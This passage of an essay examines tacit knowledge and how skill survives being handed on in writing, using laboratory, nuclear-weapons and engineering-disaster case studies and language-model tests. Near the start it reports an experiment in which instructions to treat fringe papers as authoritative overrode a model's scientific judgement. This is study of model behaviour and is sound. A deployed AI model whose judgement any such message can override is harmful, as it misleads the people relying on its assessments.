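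Collins and Thorne infer that a language model would lack the specialists' judgement from how the specialists acquired it, not from asking a model to judge this paper. The survey supports this only in part, because some of the specialists had looked the author up on the web and found no recent work in journals they trusted. The main website for physics preprints had also put his latest 40 submissions in a general category that specialists take less seriously. A model with web access could use the same clues, though a narrow worker given only one page of the paper could not. Other reasons, such as a feeling for the paper's style, would be harder to find in writing. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to find similar criteria in text, but think that relying on statistics alone would rule out every radical new idea. Physicists did consider some strange claims by Joseph Weber,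 a pioneer of the field, because he had earned their respect.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They put physics questions to ChatGPT 5.1 and had two experts mark the answers out of ten. On the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but not yet explain, the ten marks ranged from 6 to 10 and averaged 7.8. The model correctly dismissed several formulas for the constant as coincidences. So text does carry a good deal of a community's judgement, at least on matters the community has settled.

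The models did worse on a less familiar problem. Collins and colleagues told several of them that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the finding for a journal. Only one or two objected that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the waves' frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. A pair with a total mass of M suns spirals inwards until its waves reach about 4,400/M hertz, which is little more than 4 hertz here, and LIGO detects almost nothing below 10. The models had probably learned all these facts in training, but they had been asked to write up the discovery, not to check whether it was possible. A narrow worker is in the same position whenever a request contains a hidden mistake.

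Collins and colleagues also uploaded ten fringe papers on each topic to a customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream physics. Most of its marks then fell to between 0 and 2. Because the model was following instructions, the low marks don't show that it couldn't recognise fringe science. Its weights hadn't changed, so it still had whatever judgement had earned the higher marks. Training a worker to have good judgement is therefore not enough if a message can override that judgement.

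Collins and Thorne argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down the answers to more problems. They tested this in April 2025 with a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, two of which hold goats and one a car. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping is normally the right choice because it wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended swapping. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. In that case staying is better, because the first box holds a goat two times out of three.

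The models plainly missed something that people noticed, but they are now well over a year old. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would solve the puzzle once people had discussed it in print. If a later model does solve it, it will be hard to tell whether the model reasoned better or drew on that discussion. They also report a case that fits their theory badly. Collins once invented a version in which the goats relieve themselves on the way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which they find puzzling. AI systems have also proved results that nobody had proved before, which they can't have done by looking up a human answer.

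Collins and Thorne think a machine might be able to learn specialists' unwritten knowledge. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and has twice passed as one in a version of the Turing test for people. He and Thorne can imagine a language model joining such a group and learning from its conversations as he did, although, like him, it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

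## How much is lost when laboratory skill is passed on in writing

About fifty years before he wrote about language models, Harry Collins began studying the skills that scientists pass on in person. In the summer of 1971 he looked for every British laboratory that was trying to copy a new Canadian laser, and asked the scientists there how they had learned to build it. A laser suits this kind of study because a copy either works or doesn't, which makes it easy to tell whether the skill was passed on.

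### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser ran on gas at ordinary air pressure. Physicists wanted denser gas because it would give a more powerful beam, but electricity tends to cross dense gas in a single spark instead of spreading evenly through it. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short electrical pulses across the width of the laser. It had one working in early 1968 but, because of military secrecy, didn't announce it until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

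Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes seven British laboratories, two run by the government and five in universities. He found them by asking each for the names of others. To check for more, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and journal citations, but found none. He interviewed people at all seven, toured their laboratories, and later interviewed people at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

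Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Some of the seven were still building their lasers, and Collins gives no exact count of successes. People mostly used papers to find out what others had achieved, and learned how to do it through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff. Collins drew twelve links along which the important information had travelled, and four of them involved someone spending a long period at another laboratory. A single visit was often not enough, and people whose lasers still failed had to go back or telephone. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

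The experts didn't know which details mattered. A Canadian scientist saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. He noticed only because he had met the problem before. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

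The neighbours were rivals, however. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else, so they seemed open while keeping back whatever the visitor didn't think to ask about. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

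This secrecy makes the early papers a poor test of how well writing can pass on skill, since their authors were claiming priority rather than giving instructions. A later article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, is a fairer test. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The staff first phoned the authors to ask whether the measurements had to be so exact. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins published his account before they had finished the laser.

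He did not claim that contact was indispensable, since someone could always reinvent the laser. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Most groups also had little reason to struggle on with papers alone when they could arrange a visit. Western physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire struggled for much longer.

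### Twenty years of low readings

A wine glass rings when someone taps it, and the note fades as the glass loses energy. The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly this happens. It is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in one cycle. For a vibration of frequency f, the time it takes to fade to about 37 per cent of its original size is

τ = Q/(πf)

A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had been reporting Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature for about twenty years. Until 1999, nobody in the West had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a vibration took about 53 minutes to fade to 37 per cent of its initial amplitude at the Russian Q, and less than seven minutes at the best Western one. Physicists needed mirrors with a very high Q for the next gravitational-wave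 detectors, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Moscow results.

An experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder from a clamp in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal vibrating and times how long it takes to fade. Energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(thread) + 1/Q(clamp) + 1/Q(air)

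If the crystals really had a Q of 4 × 10⁸, seven-eighths of the loss in the best Western measurement, 5 × 10⁷, came from the apparatus. If three faults contributed equally to that loss, correcting one would raise the reading to only about 7 × 10⁷, correcting two would raise it to 1.2 × 10⁸, and correcting all three would raise it to 4 × 10⁸. Someone who picked up one good tip from a paper would have seen little improvement and might have decided that the tip was unimportant.

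Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports how the Glasgow group finally succeeded. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Chekhov left a Russian crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of hanging it over three weeks but measured a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had told them.

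The Glasgow group believed Chekhov's explanation, which an outsider might have taken for an excuse, because they had seen him correctly predict that a change to their apparatus would make things worse. He returned the next summer with another crystal, and they spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week. In mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such result in the West. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the Russians' success did not depend on having special crystals. By September a member of the Glasgow group who had been present for Chekhov's visits had repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians there.

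### What Glasgow learned

Collins sorts what people can learn from such visits into five categories. The first four mostly cover what he later called relational knowledge, which people could put into words but don't.

1. Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room to print.
2. Mismatched salience means that two people pay attention to different details. The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told something, and the learner doesn't know to ask.
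3. Ostensive knowledge is what someone can show by pointing but can't convey in words, diagrams or photographs.
4. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance neither person has noticed. The learner copies it anyway.
5. Uncognizable knowledge is an ability like forming sentences in one's native language, which people use without knowing how. They acquire it only by spending time with others who have it and unconsciously copying them.

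| What Glasgow learned | Collins's heading |
|---|---|
| Be patient, and keep varying the set-up for days instead of accepting a value that recurs for a morning | None given |
| Use a rougher vacuum for trial runs | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Hang the crystal on a very short thread | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Keep making tiny adjustments to the clamp | Mainly ostensive |
| Use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
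| Grease the thread with the right amount of lard or skin oil | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

Glasgow had been pumping for two and a half hours before each run, and the rougher vacuum halved that time. Chekhov used the best vacuum only for the final measurement. The short thread also saved time. If one of a thread's natural frequencies matches the crystal's, energy drains into the thread. These frequencies are further apart in a short thread, so a match is less likely and fewer set-ups are wasted.

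Greasing was harder to describe. Chekhov rubbed lard into a thick thread, wiped most of it off and hung the crystal from the thread, which left a faint track of grease on the crystal. He then hung the crystal from a fine thread placed in that track. Sometimes he greased the fine thread instead by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found it worked better with some people's skin than others', so their notebook recorded whose grease they had used. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. One experimenter told Collins he could more or less tell from the look of the greasy band whether it was right.

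Collins found no sign that any uncognizable knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow. Both groups had already learned to think and work as physicists, and he expects differences in such knowledge to show only between people with very different scientific outlooks. The sapphire case is therefore not evidence that some knowledge can never be put into a message. It fits the idea of giving workers such knowledge in training, but it also shows that shared training was not enough, because for twenty years experienced Western physicists lacked details such as the right length of thread.

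### Skills that nobody practises

A group can lose a skill it has mastered if its members stop using it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons design. Textbooks would survive, but if the last designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what the designers knew, which might take as long as the original invention. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* compares this to archaeologists teaching themselves to make Stone Age tools. It is hard to tell whether they have recovered the old skill or invented a different one.

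MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, draw their historical evidence from two countries that tried to copy the first American design. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's example, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original. Missing skill explains only part of the Soviet delay, because the country was also rebuilding after a war and had to produce scarce materials.

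MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced their judgement. They had a professional interest in saying so, but a skill is easier to lose when few people have it, and the United States had at most a few dozen experienced people in 1995. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that later builders would at least know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, and could borrow skills from related industries. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats fading skill as only one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

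The United States had a smaller loss of this kind with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some of its warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more of it for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the agency had kept few records from the 1980s, when the material was last made. Nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled all the production facilities except a small pilot plant.

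In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems added $69 million to the cost. Only $22 million of that went to fixing Fogbank production, while $23 million went to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready. GAO blames management for much of this. An unrealistic schedule and a dispute about safety rules delayed the new factory by about a year, which halved the time for relearning the process. The NNSA had also cut back practice at the pilot plant to pay for other work.

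In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material, but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Both accounts could be largely true, because a recipe can be complete as far as anyone knows and still not work. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, explains that modern cleaning methods had made the ingredients too pure, and the new material worked properly only after engineers put certain impurities back. The original makers had not recorded that an impurity mattered because they didn't know, so bringing them out of retirement to answer questions might not have helped. An apprentice trained beside them on the same equipment could have gone on making good Fogbank, without knowing why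 it worked, until somebody improved the cleaning. The engineers who solved the problem could specify how much of the impurity to add, which the original makers could not have done.

### Could somebody simply have written it down?

Most of what was missing in these cases is easy to write down now, such as the pressure for a trial run, the length of a thread, the fact that banister rail will do, and the right amount of impurity. Nukewatch, a group that supports disarmament, argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that Fogbank production only needed some renewed emphasis. An economist would add that people rarely write down what few others will use. The agency doesn't seem to have solved the wider problem, since Defense News describes a later audit that found poorly documented recipes and rarely practised processes for other specialised materials.

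The sceptic is right that almost all of the skill in these cases could eventually be put into words. Perhaps the only things still hard to describe are the amount of grease, the care needed with the clamp and the polish on the tungsten wire that the Russians sometimes used instead of silk. Better instruments might make it possible to describe even these. An Australian group also reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

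The writer has to know which details matter before writing them down, and the reader has to recognise that they matter. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, mentioned that a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal was important, and gave pork fat as an example. It also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group used a commercial laboratory grease and long suspensions until Chekhov came. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) retells the story as if grease from the physicist's nose were the missing secret, but lard worked as well, and the 1985 book had already mentioned pork fat.

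Video, like a photograph of the workbench, can record details that a writer doesn't know to include. Nature mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their methods. A film of Chekhov could have shown how short his threads were and how often he returned to the clamp. Video would not have revealed the Fogbank impurity, though, and viewers still have to notice the details that matter.

### What questions and visits add

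Collins suggests that scientific papers include a short statement of how hard the result was to get, which might do more good than several extra pages of method. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about seven runs. The Glasgow group tried twenty set-ups on the crystal that Chekhov left behind. After twenty failures, someone who had expected to need only that many would give up, but someone who had expected 165 would keep going. Two sentences in a paper could convey much of this patience, which the Glasgow group learned from Chekhov.

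Questions can fix a gap that neither side foresaw. Chekhov answered the question about the crystal in one email, and the Glasgow group, for all its skill, could not have supplied the answer itself. The American group had the most detailed article available, but still changed its plans for a laser after a phone call. Someone who has done the work must be available to answer, though, and people who knew the laser only at second hand could not fill that role. Narrow workers who leave after fifteen minutes can't answer later questions, even if, unlike the British laser builders, they have no reason to withhold anything.

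An expert working beside a learner can see what the learner is doing wrong without waiting to be asked. Chekhov could look at Glasgow's apparatus and say what he wanted to change. Even so, the two groups spent two weeks together in 1998 without getting a high reading, though a poor crystal may be part of the reason. The visits also brought Russian silk, better crystals and a reason to trust the result, so their success can't all be due to watching. Nobody gave a second laboratory the same thread and crystals, a full written account and Chekhov's email address, but no visit. That comparison would show how much the visits themselves contributed.

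The Glasgow physicists were probably better placed than the Russians to write such an account. They had recently used the wrong thread and the wrong grease and pumped too much, so they knew which instructions a newcomer would need.

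## Engineering disasters in which no one understood the whole

The Glasgow physicists wanted a skill that another group already had. But in a large engineering project, thousands of people must combine what they know, and nobody could learn all of it. When such a project fails badly, official investigators work out who knew what and whom they told. Their reports show in unusual detail what gets lost when people hand work to one another.

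### A spacecraft steered with the wrong units

Mars Climate Orbiter, the first weather satellite for another planet, left Earth in December 1998 and disappeared at Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked out its course.

Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel gradually sped the wheels up, so it occasionally had to fire small thrusters while it slowed them down, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each push (its force multiplied by its duration) and put the result in a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons,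 so the navigators' software, which treated the figures as newton-seconds, allowed for only 22 per cent of each push. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) named this unit error as the root cause of the loss.

The navigators had suspected a problem for months. At first the files had so many format errors that nobody could use them, so the navigators estimated the pushes themselves from the thruster firing times they received by email. They started using corrected files in April 1999 and saw within a week that the figures were too low. They couldn't easily tell by how much, because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from the Earth, and most of each push was sideways.

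People in Denver knew things that would have helped the navigators. The orbiter also calculated its own changes in velocity, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. The thrusters were firing 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel out the effect of sunlight on its lopsided panel, but they later dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators.

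The last planned course correction, on 15 September, was meant to bring the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive down to 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one, and the orbiter probably passed at 57 kilometres. Four days after the orbiter was lost, the navigators went through the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and two days after that somebody found the wrong units.

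JPL had a formal procedure for reporting an "incident, surprise or anomaly", which would have made somebody responsible for following up the navigators' doubts. The navigators relied on email instead, and some members of the project didn't know what the procedure was for. The navigators had also joined shortly before launch, after the design reviews, and assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier one with symmetrical panels. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) adds that the project had no systems engineer during the flight to connect the spacecraft team with the people on the ground. Neither the navigators nor the spacecraft team fully understood how controlling the orbiter's orientation affected its course.

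JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the director on the laboratory's "inability to recognize and correct this simple error", a mix-up of units. A narrow worker who knew nothing about Mars could have caught it with the specification, the thruster data and one worked example. The example was necessary because the number 10 looks the same in either unit. The investigators found no sign that anyone had run such a test from end to end. By contrast, only someone who understood both the tracking data and the thrusters could have explained the navigators' doubts.

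### A judgement without a number

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah tried to stop the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Their company made the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

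The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces testimony about the telephone conference that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that a cold ring is harder and slower to move into place. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The delay mattered because the joint opened slightly as pressure built. For the first 170 milliseconds the second ring could back up the first, but between 170 and 330 milliseconds it might not.

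Boisjoly had inspected the joints from the coldest earlier flight and found jet-black grease between the rings, covering up to 110 degrees of the circumference. Someone objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the grease from that flight was less extensive and less black. When people asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back.

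Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. One Marshall manager said he was appalled but would not launch against the company's advice. Another objected that NASA had flown 24 times without such a limit. The Thiokol group then muted the line to talk among themselves. One engineer sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went back to his photographs, but both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show its rockets were ready to fly. That night its staff were instead trying to prove that one would fail, and they couldn't.

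The next morning, the seals in a joint of the right booster failed, the Rogers Commission found. All seven people on board died when the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

Boisjoly had put most of his judgement into words, so little of it was tacit knowledge. He described the mechanism and showed physical evidence for it, but he lacked a number, which Thiokol could have calculated from its own records. The Rogers Commission later counted 21 launches at 61°F or above, of which four had damaged or sooty seals, as did all three colder launches. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest of 24 launches would all be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5)/(24 × 23 × 22), or about 1.7 per cent. This calculation requires no knowledge of rockets, but somebody had to think of including the flights with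 no damage, and the argument on the telephone was mostly about one cold flight and one warm one.

### Structural secrecy

The telephone conference lasted more than two hours and covered 14 charts, which left room for detailed discussion. Much more information was lost on the way up to the people who approved the launch than in the conference itself.

NASA had four levels of launch approval, and Marshall's booster and shuttle managers were at the third. One of them, Stanley Reinartz, decided against his deputy's advice not to tell the second level about the conference. At about half past eleven that night, he and a colleague called the manager at the second level, but they discussed only other matters, such as the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea. Marshall's director, who was not in the chain of approval, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and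 then settled it. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

An inspection crew also checked the launch pad for ice that morning. Their infrared thermometer showed about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right booster. They didn't report this because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the way an organisation divides its work can keep people from knowing things even if nobody hides anything. She calls this structural secrecy. Specialists can't easily judge each other's work, and each level shortens its reports for the one above. Senior staff may receive many documents that contain little about problems their juniors consider settled.

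Since 1982 NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to a second ring, it ruled that the shuttle shouldn't launch until somebody dealt with the problem. Marshall's booster manager waived that rule for six flights in a row without the top two levels of management knowing. His project also didn't class damage to the rings as an anomaly, so the damage led to no anomaly reports. Vaughan argues that engineers had examined the damage after each flight and judged it acceptable until they came to expect it. She thinks NASA's engineering culture gave little weight to observations without numbers, so people acting in good faith could discount what Boisjoly said.

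The Rogers Commission was harsher, finding that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself and that Thiokol's managers changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right, but Vaughan's is more worrying for a group of cooperative AI copies, which would have no customer to please but would still have to shorten their reports and decide what counts as evidence. In 2003, before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, engineers who feared that foam had damaged its wing asked for pictures of it in orbit, and managers refused.

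### A function that grew stronger

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to tip its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at higher speeds and in unusual manoeuvres, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could act repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

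In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. A faulty reading set it off again in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describe people who worked with different understandings of the same function.

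| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff assessing the hazards | Assumptions about how pilots would react | Consistent updates as the design changed |
| FAA engineers certifying the aircraft | Descriptions scattered across separate documents | A clear account of MCAS's sensor inputs and limits |
| The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Boeing's assurance that it operated far outside normal flight | News of the stronger version, which Boeing had approved about three hours before making the request |
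| The FAA board assessing pilot training | A draft manual without MCAS | Full awareness of the function |
| Airline pilots | Manuals without MCAS | Any warning that it existed |

Some people at Boeing asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. The following June a colleague wrongly told another employee that MCAS would shut down immediately if it received faulty data. That month an engineer wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but he didn't consider this a safety problem. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. It recorded this in several versions of an internal document but never told the FAA.

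Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing therefore had the knowledge needed to prevent the crashes. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the FAA.

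In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and more training. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. In their report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concede that it is difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate or just poor judgement. Either way, someone who sees only a short description can't tell what it leaves out.

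### Wrong facts, unwelcome judgements and interactions nobody owned

A written fact was wrong in the Mars Climate Orbiter failure, and parts of the MAX's paperwork were out of date. This is the easiest kind of failure to fix. A worker can compare each number with its specification, and software can alert everyone who relies on a figure when it changes. Narrow workers might do this checking better than people, since they would be cheap and wouldn't get bored.

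Boisjoly's judgement wasn't in a form his listeners would accept. He had no number to check, so more checking wouldn't have helped. Organisations can deal with this by changing their rules. For example, they can let an experienced person delay a decision by giving a reason without a probability, or require proof that a launch is safe instead of proof that it isn't. A scheme that only passes on answers in a fixed format would need a similar exception.

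On the 737 MAX, nobody had the job of seeing how several design choices would interact. MCAS could use the stabiliser to push the nose down hard, relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly and was unknown to pilots. These factors were much more dangerous together than separately. Assigning a worker to every combination of parts would be hard because there are so many. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, which a large group of AI workers could check easily, but nearly four million groups of four. Each worker would also need an up-to-date description of every part in its group. Someone who understood the whole machine well would know which few combinations to worry about.

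In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguish component knowledge, which is knowledge of how each part works, from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts fit together. They studied companies that made machines for printing circuits on silicon wafers. One of them, Kasper, was a leader in machines that held a patterned mask against the wafer. Canon then built a machine that kept a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer. It used much the same parts, but the mechanism that set the gap now had to be far more accurate, which changed what the other parts had to do. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

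Henderson and Clark argue that architectural knowledge gets built into an organisation's habits, such as who talks to whom and which details people feel safe to ignore. These habits save time while the design stays the same, but people keep following them when the connections between parts change. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX had a similar weakness. The FAA could certify a new version of an old aircraft by reviewing the changes and the areas they affected, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects.

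Dividing a problem among narrow workers requires guessing which parts affect each other. If the guess is right, each worker may need only a page of information. But if one worker's answer creates a new connection between parts, someone has to notice it and revise the plan. That is hard for the workers to do, because each sees only part of the problem.

### Why airliners usually work

Nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, yet airliners are very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave a five-year worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 7,000 to 8,000 years, on average, before a fatal crash. Large physics experiments also work without anyone understanding the whole. About 3,000 scientists work on each of the two largest detectors at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva,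 and none of them could explain every magnet, chip and line of code. In 2012 both groups announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

So people can build enormously complicated things without anyone holding the whole design in their head. Several practices make this possible:

- Engineers write down what each part must do for its neighbours, keep a record of their assumptions, and don't change either without telling the people affected.
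- They design systems so that one failure won't cause a catastrophe, which protects passengers even from interactions that nobody foresaw. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor ignored this principle.
- They test the whole machine as well as its parts. Physicists check that a new detector correctly measures familiar particles before they trust it to find new ones.
- Independent groups check important results. CERN's two main detectors have different designs and separate teams, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

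In 2011 a particle physics experiment called OPERA reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The team later found that a loose fibre-optic cable had upset its timing, and other experiments found that neutrinos did not exceed the speed of light. Few physicists would have thought about a detail as mundane as the cable, but they knew the result was surprising enough to need checking.

Narrow workers could follow all of these practices to some extent. But engineers also depend on people with a wider view. A systems engineer's job is to understand how the parts of a project affect each other, and an inspector may have seen the same kind of fault on another aircraft. After Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, the Mishap Investigation Board recommended that the whole team of the sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, meet for 15 minutes every morning. It also suggested keeping anyone who raised a concern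 involved until somebody had resolved it, and placing a navigator among the spacecraft engineers, much as physicists visit each other's laboratories. A strict page-at-a-time scheme would rule out both these measures and the people with a wider view.

Like a ship's navigators, airliner designers have a long history to draw on. The 737 MAX was the thirteenth model in a family that the FAA first certified in 1967, and decades of flights, tests and accident reports show which interactions matter. The good record of airliners therefore supports dividing work on a familiar kind of machine when some people watch over the whole.

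### What famous failures leave out

Nobody can tell from these disasters how often divided work fails, because investigators choose cases that have already gone wrong. Suppose in 80 of 100 space missions, someone emails about a problem and nobody follows up. Four of those 80 missions fail, and the 20 without an ignored email all succeed. An investigator who studies only the failures will find an ignored email every time, even though 95 per cent of the missions with one succeeded.

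Something like this may be true of Challenger. A Marshall manager testified to the Rogers Commission that the discussion the night before the launch was similar to those before many earlier flights. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, NASA had often overruled doubts and then launched successfully. The Mars investigators also accepted that mistakes occur on every spacecraft project. They reviewed some successful missions for their second report but also relied on the findings of seven other failure investigations.

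Engineering disasters can show how people lose knowledge when they divide their work, but we have no airliner or space shuttle built without divided work to compare them with. To measure the effect of division, researchers would have to give the same problems to people who can see the whole problem and to people who can see only part of it.

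## What happened when people solved problems in ten-minute turns

In the autumn of 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles in relay. The first player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this, took over both for the next ten minutes, and the chain continued until somebody found the answer. Ought (2018) was also building software that split questions into trees, but here it wanted to see how people would divide up a problem without an imposed structure.

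The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that checks answers automatically. In one, the player must find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291 ways, so the player has to think of a method and write a program to carry it out. Ought expected one of its players working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

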